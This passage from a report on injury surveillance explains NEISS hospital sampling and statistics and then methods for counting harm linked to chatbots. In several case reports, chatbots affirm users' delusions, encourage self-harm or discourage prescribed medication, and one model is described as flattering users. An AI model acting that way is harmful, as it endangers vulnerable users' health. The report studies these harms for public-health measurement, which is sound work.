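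CPSC calculates the weights again each month because the set of reporting hospitals changes. For most hospitals in stratum *h*, the formula until 1998 was:

weight = (*N* / *n*) × (*n′* / *r*)

For each stratum, *N* is the number of hospitals on the list, *n* is the number selected, *n′* is the number of selected hospitals that actually have a working emergency department, and *r* is the number that reported that month.

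Schroeder and Ault calculate the weight for small hospitals in October 1979. The list contained 4,290 of them and CPSC had selected 42, so the basic weight was 4,290 / 42 = 102.14. Four of the 42 turned out to have no emergency department. Only 25 of the remaining 38 reported, so the adjustment was 38 / 25 = 1.52. The final weight was 102.14 × 1.52 = 155.26.

The four selected hospitals without emergency departments represent other hospitals on the list that also had none, so they are not missing data. Since 38 of the 42 selected hospitals had an emergency department, about 3,881 of the 4,290 on the list probably did too. Dividing that estimate among the 25 reporting hospitals again gives 155.26 each.

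The adjustment for the 13 hospitals that did not report is less reliable, because it assumes that they treated about as many injuries per hospital, of the same kinds, as the 25 that did. If the missing hospitals were mostly rural, for example, the estimate would include too few tractor injuries, and a formula based only on the number of hospitals could not correct that.

The national estimate is the sum, over all reporting hospitals, of each hospital's weight multiplied by its number of cases:

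estimate = Σ (weight × cases)

Ten bicycle injuries at one of the small hospitals in October 1979 therefore added about 1,553 to that month's national estimate. Ten such injuries at one of the busiest hospitals, with a basic weight of 22.33, added about 223 if all hospitals in its stratum reported.

A hospital's weight depends on its chance of selection, which a merger can change. In 1984, a small hospital in the sample merged with another small hospital. The merged hospital would have been in the sample if either of the original two had been selected, so it had almost twice the usual chance of selection, and CPSC cut its weight from 102.14 to 51.30.

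Since 1999, CPSC has also multiplied the weights by a ratio that corrects for changes in the number of emergency visits. *The NEISS Sample (Design and Implementation) 1997 to Present* (Schroeder and Ault, 2001) gives the figures for small and medium hospitals. The sample-based estimate was 48.7 million visits in 1998, but an updated list of hospitals showed 49.0 million, so CPSC raised the weights by 0.7%. For small hospitals in October 1999, the resulting weight was (3,179 / 48) × (48 / 47) × 1.007 = 68.11.

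### Sampling error when the unit is a hospital

CPSC randomly selects hospitals rather than individual patients. If a selected hospital serves a town with many cyclists, all its bicycle injuries enter the sample together. The precision of an estimate therefore depends mainly on the number of hospitals and how much they differ, and much less on the number of injury records.

To calculate the error, analysts first multiply each hospital's cases by its weight. They then measure how far these weighted figures spread around their average within each stratum:

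variance = Σ over strata of [*r* / (*r* − 1)] × Σ (weighted cases − stratum average)²

The standard error is the square root of the variance. The coefficient of variation is the standard error divided by the estimate.

Suppose a stratum contains 1,000 hospitals and four of them report, so each has a weight of 250. The four hospitals treat 10, 20, 30 and 60 cases of an injury. The weighted figures are 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 15,000, and the estimate is their sum, 30,000. Their average is 7,500, and the squared differences from it total 87.5 million. Multiplying by 4/3 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 10,800. The coefficient of variation is 36%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8,400 to 51,600, even though the sample contains 120 cases.

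CPSC treats an estimate as potentially unreliable if it is below 1,200, is based on fewer than 20 recorded cases or has a coefficient of variation above 33%. The estimate in the example is large enough and is based on enough cases, but its coefficient of variation is too high.

The same effect appears in the real data. For 2023, CPSC estimated 3.1 million injuries associated with home furnishings from 80,388 recorded cases, with a coefficient of variation of 9%. If those cases had been an independent random sample of patients, the coefficient would have been about 0.4%. Recording more injuries at the same hospitals would barely reduce the 9%.

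Rare injuries are harder to estimate. For the sample that began in 1997, Schroeder and Ault give typical coefficients of variation of 6% for an estimate of 1.5 million injuries, 13% for 10,000 and 22% for 1,200. The 95% interval around the estimate of 1,200 ran from 680 to 1,720, so an analyst could easily miss a rise of a third from one year to the next.

The estimates have also become less precise. For nursery equipment, the coefficient of variation rose from 8% in the first nine months of 1997 to 14% in 2023. The 2023 estimate of 90,039 injuries has a confidence interval of about 65,000 to 115,000. Much of the loss of precision is probably because fewer hospitals were reporting by then and the sample design was more than 25 years old.

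The sampling error does not include injuries that the coders overlook. If they miss one eligible case in ten at every hospital, the national estimate will be 10% too low, and adding hospitals won't correct it. To check this, someone has to read the same records independently and count the missed cases. CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Review* (2000) describes a three-month pilot in 1997 that tested how effectively NEISS captured all injuries at a random sample of 21 of its hospitals. The pilot showed that expanding NEISS to all injuries was feasible, and the All Injury Program followed in 2000. However, Route Fifty reports that the manual coding system still produces tens of thousands of erroneous data points a year.

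### Keeping the trend when the sample changes

A change of sample can look like a change in the number of injuries. When CPSC introduced its new sample in 1997, it ran the old one alongside it for nine months. The old sample gave a national estimate of 9,258,592 injuries, and the new one gave 8,436,476 for the same period, which is 8.9% lower. An analyst who joined the two series without adjustment would have mistaken this difference between samples for a fall in injuries.

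CPSC used the overlap to correct its earlier estimates. The old sample came from a 1985 list of hospitals and the new one from a 1995 list, so the agency assumed that the gap between their estimates had grown evenly over those ten years. It applied a tenth of the change to the estimate for 1986, two tenths to 1987 and so on. The estimate for 1990 therefore fell by half of 8.9%, or about 4.4%. The assumption may be wrong, but readers can see it and replace it with a better one. A news-based list can't be corrected this way, because nobody can measure how last year's journalists would have covered this year's events.

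The agency ran the old and new designs side by side again throughout 2024, with 77 hospitals reporting under each and 69 under both. A similar overlap would be even more important for NEISS-R, which would change both the hospitals and how cases are found in their records.

### Follow-back investigations

A medical record might show that a patient fell from a scooter but not whether the brakes failed. CPSC therefore selects some cases for follow-back investigation, in which staff interview the patient, a relative or a witness and sometimes inspect the product. A visit takes about four and a half hours, and a telephone or online interview about 20 minutes. Investigators try to establish how the person, product and surroundings interacted. CPSC uses the results to identify defects and to judge whether a recall, safety standard or public warning might help.

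Follow-back interviews can also test the accuracy of NEISS product codes. *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns* (Tark, 2026) includes a special study that compares NEISS scooter codes with the products investigators verified. It also estimates how injuries divide between rented and privately owned e-scooters.

Of some 450,000 product-related cases a year, CPSC selects about 7,000 for investigation. It reaches 1,025 of those patients or their families and completes 750 investigations, or 11% of the cases selected. When it wants results that apply to all cases of a certain kind, it selects them at random and adjusts the weights for people who don't respond. Because so few respond, the results still depend heavily on whether those people resemble the ones who don't.

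Most completed investigations begin with reports from outside NEISS. CPSC receives more than 525,000 cases a year from newspapers, complaints, death certificates, coroners and other sources. It selects about 4,000 of them for investigation and completes 2,950, or 74%. These anecdotal reports could not be used to rank hazards in the 1960s, but they are still the main source of detailed accounts of how people get hurt. NEISS provides the estimates of how often similar injuries occur.

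### Limits of emergency-department data

NEISS counts only people who go to an emergency department, so it misses those who see a family doctor, treat themselves or die before reaching hospital. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Product Safety* (2025) cites 12.7 million emergency-treated product injuries in 2023. CPSC estimated that there were 34 million product injuries of all kinds a year between 2018 and 2020. The years differ, but the figures suggest that emergency departments treat a little more than a third of product injuries.

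Changes in medical care can also affect NEISS trends, because the sample design controls which hospitals are included but not whether patients visit them. If more people with sprained wrists went to walk-in clinics, the NEISS estimate would fall even if just as many people sprained their wrists.

A NEISS estimate gives the number of injuries "associated with (but not necessarily caused by)" a product, in CPSC's words. If a toddler trips on a rug and hits a table, the coordinator records the table, so tables could rank first in injuries to young children without being defective. An investigator still has to establish why the injuries happened.

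NEISS does not measure exposure either. Bicycles may have ranked first for children in the 1970s partly because many children rode them often.

The records are also incomplete. Coordinators work from what hospital staff wrote down and do not interview patients. In the 2023 data, the patient's race was unknown in 25% of cases, even though it is a standard field. Details that staff don't routinely ask about are probably missing more often.

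### Which conditions hold for chatbots

Several conditions that made NEISS possible also hold for harm from chatbots. Researchers could draw a sample from the same list of hospitals, and it would not depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. Some of the most serious harms, such as suicide attempts, bring people to emergency departments. Exposure may even be easier to measure than it is for most household products, because AI companies can count users and conversations.

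Other conditions hold only in part. A lawn mower injures someone at a known moment, but a chatbot may affect someone over months and alongside many other influences, which makes causation much harder to judge. Dependence and delusions may never lead to an emergency visit. Reporting rules also limit what hospitals record. With the All Injury Program halted, they are back to CPSC's narrower criteria, which exclude suicide attempts by adults, as KFF Health News notes. The agency plans to screen records for self-harm under NEISS-R, but its acting chairman justified this by citing products such as those that cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

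The most important condition is that someone names the product in the record. A doctor treating a deep cut on the foot will ask what caused it, and "lawn mower" is the natural answer. A doctor treating an overdose needs to know which drug the patient took and how much, but can treat it without knowing that the patient discussed it with a chatbot. The patient may not mention the chatbot or think it relevant.

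The All Injury Program expected 38,000 records of self-inflicted violence a year. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 1% of those cases, or 380. If doctors noted the chatbot in 5% of them, the sample would contain 19 records, one fewer than CPSC's minimum for a reliable estimate. If publicity then led doctors to note it in 10%, there would be 38 records, and the national estimate would double without any change in the harm. A random sample of hospitals would thus share the main weakness of a news-based list, which is that its counts depend on publicity.

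NEISS also depended on people to make sure records named the product. Its coordinators work in or with the hospitals, and staff there receive training in what to write down. KFF Health News warns that this training may end when software takes over the coding. For chatbots, staff would have to ask every relevant patient the same question about chatbots. Interviewing a random sample of patients whose records mention no chatbot could then show how many cases the question had missed. At the completion rate of NEISS's follow-back investigations, completing 1,000 interviews would require selecting about 9,300 patients.

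## Deciding what counts as a case and whether the chatbot caused it

Hospital staff who ask every patient about chatbots still need a *case definition*, a written rule for which events to count. Without one, a nurse at one hospital might count anyone who has ever asked ChatGPT about depression, while a nurse at another counts only patients whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt themselves.

"Chatbot harm" can mean at least four things, and investigators would look for each in a different place:

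| What happens | Example | Where investigators could find it |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe reply | The chatbot agrees that a user's neighbours are spying on them | Company logs; tests in which researchers pose as users |
| A conversation showing distress | A user tells the chatbot they want to die | Company logs; conversations that users donate |
| A person's condition worsens | A user's delusion hardens over a month and they stop working | Surveys; clinic records; interviews with users and relatives |
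| An injury or death | A user hurts themselves and goes to hospital | Emergency records; death certificates; coroners' and police reports |

None of these sources covers all four. A company can read the chatbot's reply but rarely learns whether the user ended up in hospital, while a coroner may never see the person's phone. Relatives and doctors often don't know about the conversations. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey in which 63% of the 12- to 21-year-olds who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody.

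Mentions of suicide, faulty chatbot replies and harm to users are different events, so a count of one can't substitute for a count of another. Many people who mention suicide to a chatbot get a good reply and come to no harm, and some people get worse after a faultless reply.

### Two case definitions

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template called SORT, adapted from one that doctors use to phrase clinical questions. Its four parts are the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. Together they form the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

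The team's own self-harm question is about conversations, so its answer is a count of bad replies. An agency could instead count people harmed by making people the subject, as the two definitions below illustrate.

| | Worsened delusions | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | US residents aged 18 or over | US residents aged 10 or over |
| **Opportunity** | Talked to a conversational AI system during the year | Talked to a conversational AI system during the year |
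| **Risk event** | A delusion began or grew markedly worse within 30 days after a conversation in which the system affirmed it | The person intentionally injured themselves or died by suicide within 30 days after a conversation in which the system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it |
| **Timeframe** | Calendar year | Calendar year |
| **Suspected** | The patient, a relative or a clinician reports the change, and the person used a chatbot in the 30 days before it | A hospital, coroner or relative reports the injury or death, and the person used a chatbot in the 30 days before it |
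| **Probable** | A clinician has assessed the delusion, and the patient or someone who read the conversation describes replies that affirmed it | A medical or death record gives the injury as intentional, and the survivor or someone who read the conversation describes such replies |
| **Confirmed** | A clinician has assessed and dated the change, and a saved conversation shows such replies before it | The record gives the injury as intentional, and a saved conversation shows such replies before it |
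| **Not a case** | The chatbot features in the delusion, but the person did not use one | The injury was accidental, or the conversation came after it |

The three levels of certainty come from outbreak investigation. In a food-poisoning outbreak, a suspected case might be anyone with the symptoms, a probable case someone who also ate at the restaurant, and a confirmed case someone with a positive laboratory test. For chatbot harm, the nearest equivalent of the test is a saved conversation. An agency should publish all three counts, because families may get better at saving conversations, which would move cases from suspected to confirmed without any change in the harm.

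Small differences in how a case is defined can change the count a great deal. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for AI-related words. They kept patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and sorted them by hand. In 28 patients, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something unrelated, such as finding recipes. Counting any delusion involving AI would have doubled the count from 28 to 56. Two raters agreed on 86% of classifications, and a third person settled the rest.

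For self-harm, the hardest judgement is often whether the person meant to injure themselves. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues) describes how the US system that compiles records of violent deaths decides this. Staff compare the death certificate, the coroner's or medical examiner's report and the police report, and follow the preponderance of evidence. If two list the death as a suicide and the third lists the intent as undetermined, staff record a suicide. A chatbot register could use the same rule.

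The 30-day limit is arbitrary. A shorter one would miss harms that build slowly, and a longer one would include more coincidences. If someone uses a chatbot every day, every event falls within the limit, whatever its length, so the two higher levels also depend on what the chatbot wrote.

A definition can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing the number of full matches with the number of partial ones, such as adult cases when the question is about teenagers. If partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the analyst may need to broaden the question.

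### What a confirmed case does not establish

Two episodes in the same woman show how the delusion definition would work. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her chat logs contain replies that encouraged the belief, and doctors admitted her to hospital hours later, so she would be a confirmed case. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant. Three months later, after more lost sleep, she had a second episode, largely without encouragement from the chatbot. That episode alone would be only a suspected case.

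Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his 30s who became manic after taking several recreational drugs. ChatGPT told him that his brain was not fried but "finally unboxed", and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic. This too would be a confirmed case, since the transcript and the diagnosis are both on record. Yet his doctors consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

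"Confirmed" means that the chatbot's replies and the harm both happened and that the replies came first, not that they caused the harm. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, concludes that no reported case has established a causal link.

The OECD defines an incident as an event where an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, so each coder has to guess what would have happened without the AI. It is more practical to define cases by what staff can observe and to estimate causation separately, by comparing groups of people or time periods.

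### Messages, conversations, users and user-weeks

The same events give different rates depending on what the analyst divides by. Suppose each of a chatbot's 1,000 users has five ten-message conversations a week for four weeks. Eight users mention suicidal thoughts, four of them in only one week and the other four in every week. In a week when a user mentions them, the user does so in two conversations, with three such messages in each. A *user-week* is one person using the chatbot in one week.

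| Unit | With suicidal thoughts | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 120 | 200,000 | 0.06% |
| Conversations | 40 | 20,000 | 0.2% |
| User-weeks | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Users over four weeks | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

The highest rate is 13 times the lowest, although all four describe the same eight people. A company could report any of them truthfully.

A weekly rate also can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how often the same people are counted again in later weeks. If 0.5% of users mention suicidal thoughts each week, the yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.5%, if they are always the same people, to 26%, if they are different people every week. Mengesha and colleagues had to work from a weekly rate for ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that their method may count a conversation several times if it lasts more than a week.

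Bergson and colleagues found 28 cases among 215,712 patients, or 0.013%, and write that this "converges with" OpenAI's figures for possible psychosis or mania, which are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. But the hospital figure is a share of patients over more than three years, and it depends on clinicians having recorded the chatbot use, so its closeness to the share of messages is not evidence that either number is right.

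The most useful unit for public health is usually people harmed per year. A company testing a new model would do better to count replies, because it can do that within days.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

In the United States, 48,824 people died by suicide in 2024 (American Association of Suicidology, *U.S.A. Suicide*, 2026). About half of US adults use chatbots (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, and people who died were as likely as anyone else to use them, about 24,000 of those who died would have been chatbot users, or more than 450 a week.

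Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a similar estimate for the whole world. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reports that he put the number of people who die by suicide at 15,000 a week, and calculated that about 1,500 of them would be ChatGPT users if a tenth of the world's population used it.

The US calculation simplifies in several ways:

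- The deaths are from 2024 and the survey from February 2026. With 2024's level of use, about a third of adults, the result would be about 16,000.
- Use varies with age, and so does suicide. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* gives the highest suicide rate for people aged 80 and over, while Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that only 20% of people aged 65 and over search for information with chatbots, compared with 54% of those under 30. This would lower the result.
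- People in distress may use chatbots more than others do, which would raise it.
- The survey covers anyone who ever uses a chatbot. Fewer people will have used one in the month before they died, and fewer still will have talked to it about suicide.

The last point explains why the suspected level of the self-harm definition is so weak. It would include thousands of deaths in which the chatbot had only helped with something unrelated, such as a recipe. Far fewer coincidental cases would meet the confirmed level, because it requires a particular kind of reply shortly before the injury.

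The calculation does not show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised users' risk of suicide by 5%, they would cause about 1,200 deaths a year. But an error of 2.5 percentage points in the estimated share of adults who use chatbots would change the expected number of users among the dead by the same amount. Even if researchers knew exactly which of the dead had used a chatbot, they would need an equally precise figure for chatbot use among similar people who did not die to tell whether chatbots raised the risk.

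National suicide totals are no more sensitive. About 49,000 people died by suicide in 2022 and again in 2024, while chatbot use grew from very little to about a third of adults. At 2024's level of use, a 5% increase in users' risk would have added some 800 deaths, or less than 2% of the total. Changes in the economy or in access to treatment could easily hide an increase of that size.

### People in distress may use chatbots more

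Comparing users with non-users can also mislead. Take an invented population of 1 million in which chatbots have no effect. In a year, 1% of the 100,000 people in distress attempt suicide, as do 0.05% of the other 900,000. Among people in distress, 30% use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 8% of the rest.

The 102,000 such users then make 336 suicide attempts, or 33 per 10,000, and the 898,000 non-users make 1,114, or 12 per 10,000. Users attempt suicide at 2.7 times the rate of non-users, solely because distress leads people to chatbots. Epidemiologists call this pattern *reverse causation* when the harm, or its early stages, leads to the exposure.

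There is good reason to expect that people who are already lonely or unwell are more likely to use chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of students using a companion app were lonely, against 53% of comparable students. In the youth survey that Kahlon and colleagues cite, the odds of having recently discussed mental health with a doctor were 1.9 times as high among users as among non-users. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* argues that people in the early stages of psychosis may seek out AI companionship, so heavy use could be a symptom.

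A one-time survey can't establish whether AI use or the harm came first. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, which surveyed 20,847 people, found that daily AI users aged 45 to 64 had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The depression might have followed the AI use, preceded it or had the same cause, such as losing a job.

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show whether chatbot use came before a harm or after it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Greater use did, however, predict more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. The effect may run both ways, though Folk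 and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) began with 1,182 users of Character.AI, of whom 439 remained about a year later. If the users who fared worst were the least likely to answer again, the remaining 37% would look healthier than the original group. The researchers corrected for drop-out statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left.

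### Comparisons that can separate cause from coincidence

A *case-control study* compares people who came to harm with people who did not. Suppose 120 of 200 patients treated for self-harm had used a chatbot for emotional support in the previous month, compared with 80 of 200 people from the general population. The odds of use are 120/80 among the patients and 80/120 among the controls, so the odds ratio is 2.25. If the controls are instead 200 patients with depression who have not harmed themselves, and 110 of them had used a chatbot this way, the odds ratio falls to 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.8.

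The study's findings depend heavily on the choice of controls. Comparing cases with the general population leaves the effect of distress in the result. Comparing them with depressed people removes most of that effect, but if chatbots made some of those people depressed, it also removes part of the harm the study is meant to detect. The study also needs equally good information on both groups. Relatives who search a dead person's phone may find far more chatbot conversations than a healthy control remembers from the past month.

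*Self-controlled studies* compare periods in the same person's life rather than different people, which cancels out anything that stays constant, such as genes or a long-standing illness. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviews the two main kinds, which researchers use to study the side effects of drugs and vaccines.

In a *case-crossover study*, researchers start with a harm and look at what happened before it. In one example from the review, researchers compared antibiotic use in the 14 days before a heart attack with use in 100 earlier periods of the same length. For chatbots, researchers might take 300 people treated for self-harm and compare the week before the injury with a week two months earlier. If 45 people had long conversations with a chatbot only in the week before the injury, and 30 only in the earlier week, the odds ratio is 45/30, or 1.5. The other 225 people,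 who had such conversations in both weeks or neither, don't affect the ratio.

Because chatbot use is growing, people are more likely to have used one in the later week even if chatbots do no harm. A *case-time-control study* corrects for this by making the same comparison among people who were not injured. If 36 of them had long conversations only in the later week and 30 only in the earlier one, the trend alone produces an odds ratio of 36/30, or 1.2. Dividing the injured group's odds ratio of 1.5 by 1.2 gives a corrected odds ratio of 1.25. The correction works only if use was growing equally fast in both groups.

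A *self-controlled case series* starts from the exposure and counts harm before and after it. Suppose 108 people started using a companion app and were treated for self-harm within the same 364 days. If 12 of the injuries happened in the 28 days after the person started and 96 in the other 336 days, the rate ratio is (12/28)/(96/336), or 1.5.

This design requires that the harm does not change later exposure, which is doubtful for chatbots. The care plan for the man Shah and Morrin treated included "no ChatGPT", while other people might download a companion app because of a crisis. The standard version also fails when the outcome is death, because death ends the observation period. A case-crossover study can include deaths because it uses only the time before them.

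Both kinds work best for brief exposures and sudden, precisely dated harms. They suit a suicide attempt after one long conversation much better than a delusion that grew over six months of daily use. They need dated records of use, which in practice means chat logs or company data. They also don't control for causes that change from week to week. A man whose partner leaves him may talk to a chatbot all night and hurt himself the next day, and comparing that night with an earlier period in his life can't separate the chatbot's effect from the breakup's.

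### Using product changes as experiments

Companies often change their chatbots, and the date of a change does not depend on how any one user is feeling. If a company gives some users a safer model in January and others the same model in March, the second group shows what would have happened to the first group from January to March without it. The comparison is strongest if the company assigns users to the groups at random. Researchers also need to measure outcomes the same way in both groups.

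Deaths are too rare for most such comparisons. At the national suicide rate of 14.4 per 100,000 people a year, about 111 of 10 million users would die by suicide in four weeks. With two groups of that size, chance could produce a difference of up to 29 deaths, about a quarter of the expected deaths in each group. Analysts would need a longer delay between groups or a more common outcome, such as calls to a crisis line.

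*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tried a version of this with public data. The researchers studied 19 dated changes to AI companions, such as Replika's removal of erotic role-play, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to check for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% after a change (95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise). The rise was larger when the change removed something users relied on for the relationship.

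Software classified the posts, so the result describes what people wrote, not whether they came to harm. The selection of changes also favours finding distress, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access altogether or there was a documented negative reaction to it. And the study measures the effect of altering or losing a companion, not the effect of having one. It does suggest that restrictions can hurt people too. Of the 30 changes they catalogued, companies made 15 at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons.

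### Counting harms averted

A chatbot might also talk someone out of suicide. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) list reduced loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts among the claimed benefits of AI companionship, but call its psychological effects hotly contested. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis has to consider *net harm*, the harm AI causes minus the harm it averts.

The evidence for benefits is strongest for chatbots that deliver structured therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of therapy and companion chatbots, reports that therapy chatbots can reduce symptoms in the short term, but that the evidence on companions is more preliminary. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which loneliness fell over a semester in both groups, but faster among participants who had the AI programme. The difference was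 very small (standardised effect 0.03). Results from purpose-built programmes like this one may not apply to people who confide in a general assistant.

Harms averted are also harder to count, because a person who decides against suicide after a conversation leaves no hospital record. Suppose 1,000 people in a large group would hurt themselves without a chatbot. With a chatbot, 150 of them do not hurt themselves, but 100 others in the group do. A perfect search for cases would find those 100. A randomised comparison would find 950 injuries with the chatbot and 1,000 without it, which might lead a company to announce that its product prevents self-harm.

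Both findings would be correct. A regulator deciding whether to ban the chatbot would need the net figure, and engineers trying to fix it would need the 100 cases. Analysts should also estimate the net effect separately for groups such as teenagers and people with a history of psychosis, because in the overall average, a benefit to many mildly lonely users could outweigh serious harm to a few.

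## Sampling hospitals, clinics and death records

Hospitals and clinics write notes on every patient, so the easiest way to look for chatbot cases is to search those notes. Psychiatrists in Denmark and the United States have done this and found cases, but their results depend heavily on what staff happened to write down.

### A search of 10.7 million notes

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University searched the records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Staff there wrote 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The team looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had supplied (Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*).

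The search returned 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers independently judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to each patient's symptoms, then discussed the cases they disagreed on. They found possible harm in 38 patients.

Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The other 16 had problems such as mania or obsessive checking, with fewer than five patients in each group. The team could not describe individual cases because readers might have recognised the patients, so outsiders can't check the classifications.

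The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. Staff have less reason to record a pleasant conversation than an alarming one, so these figures don't measure the balance of harm and benefit.

Of the 53,974 patients, 38 had a recorded case, or about 7 in 10,000. The share whom chatbots harmed could be higher, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The search found a case only if someone brought up the subject and staff recorded it using one of the 22 search terms. It would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or "an AI". But some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot, so the figure isn't a firm minimum.

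The share of chatbot use that the notes capture can be roughly estimated. If only 5% of the patients had talked to a chatbot about their mental health, that would be about 2,700 people. The notes mention chatbots, for any purpose, for just 126 patients, so they would have recorded fewer than one in 20 of those users.

Mentions of chatbots became more frequent during the study. Some increase was inevitable, because ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and its use then grew quickly. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He welcomes that awareness because he believes many more cases have gone undetected.

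Introducing AI note-taking software could also make a psychiatric hospital's notes mention chatbots more often, even if patients brought them up no more than before. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* found that primary-care notes contained more neuropsychiatric symptoms when doctors used AI to write them.

Analysts can partly check for these effects by also tracking harmless mentions of chatbots. If notes that mention using chatbots for recipes and homework increase as fast as notes that link them to delusions, growing use or awareness is the likelier explanation for the increase. The check fails if news stories prompt staff to ask about chatbots only when a patient has delusions.

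### The Vanderbilt search

Bergson and colleagues found their 28 Vanderbilt patients through a similar search, covering December 2022 to April 2026. The rates for delusions alone look similar, at 2.0 recorded cases per 10,000 patients in Denmark and 1.3 per 10,000 at Vanderbilt. This similarity is weak evidence that either rate is right, because the hospitals treat different patients, the periods differ and neither team knows what share of cases its clinicians recorded.

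Clinicians at Vanderbilt searched the records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Hospitals where nobody had noticed such patients had less reason to look, so Vanderbilt was not a random choice of hospital.

A single clinician may also account for a large share of the cases. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a *New York Times* article for which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. If those seven are among the 28 cases, a quarter of them came from one psychologist.

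Uneven recording could also distort the study's other findings. Of the 28 patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 who had used chatbots for something unrelated. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis are especially vulnerable. But clinicians may also take fuller histories from new patients and so hear about chatbots more often.

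Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI's May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users. That period covered about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. The model may explain some of the excess, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were growing at the same time.

### What clinics find when they ask

Patients often don't volunteer that they use chatbots. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 42 of the students who had used chatbots for their mental health were in therapy or had been in the past. Of these, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot, though some of the 35 may have finished therapy before they started using one.

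*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month survey of new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30%) said they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Among the 197 users who answered a further question, 121 had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of those 121 had found it unhelpful. An unhelpful reply isn't necessarily harmful, but a hospital would want to ask these patients more about it.

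Another 236 patients skipped the main question. The true share would be 23% if none of them had used a chatbot this way and 46% if all of them had. Diel and colleagues estimated from the patients' age, sex and diagnoses that 29.5% had. This estimate is reassuring only if users did not skip the question for reasons such as embarrassment.

Lindo (2026), in *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, reports a much smaller audit in which 28 patients with anxiety, depression or stress at a clinic in Ibadan, Nigeria, were asked directly about harm. Three of them (11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 27%) said that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a distressing exchange with a chatbot. In the Danish records, suicidal thoughts or self-harm were the main problem in six cases among 53,974 patients, or 0.01%.

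The gap between 11% and 0.01% doesn't measure under-recording, because the patients and the questions differed. The Ibadan clinicians asked about stress from technology, which may have encouraged patients to blame it. The audit's numbers are also inconsistent, since it started with 38 patients and excluded seven, which should leave 31.

There is no standard question yet for asking patients about their use of AI. In *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) offer clinicians a guide to discussing how and why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily lives. They advise clinicians to adapt the conversation to each patient, which makes sense for treatment. Surveillance, however, requires staff to ask every eligible patient the same thing, whether or not they suspect a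 chatbot was involved.

### A chatbot module for a hospital sample

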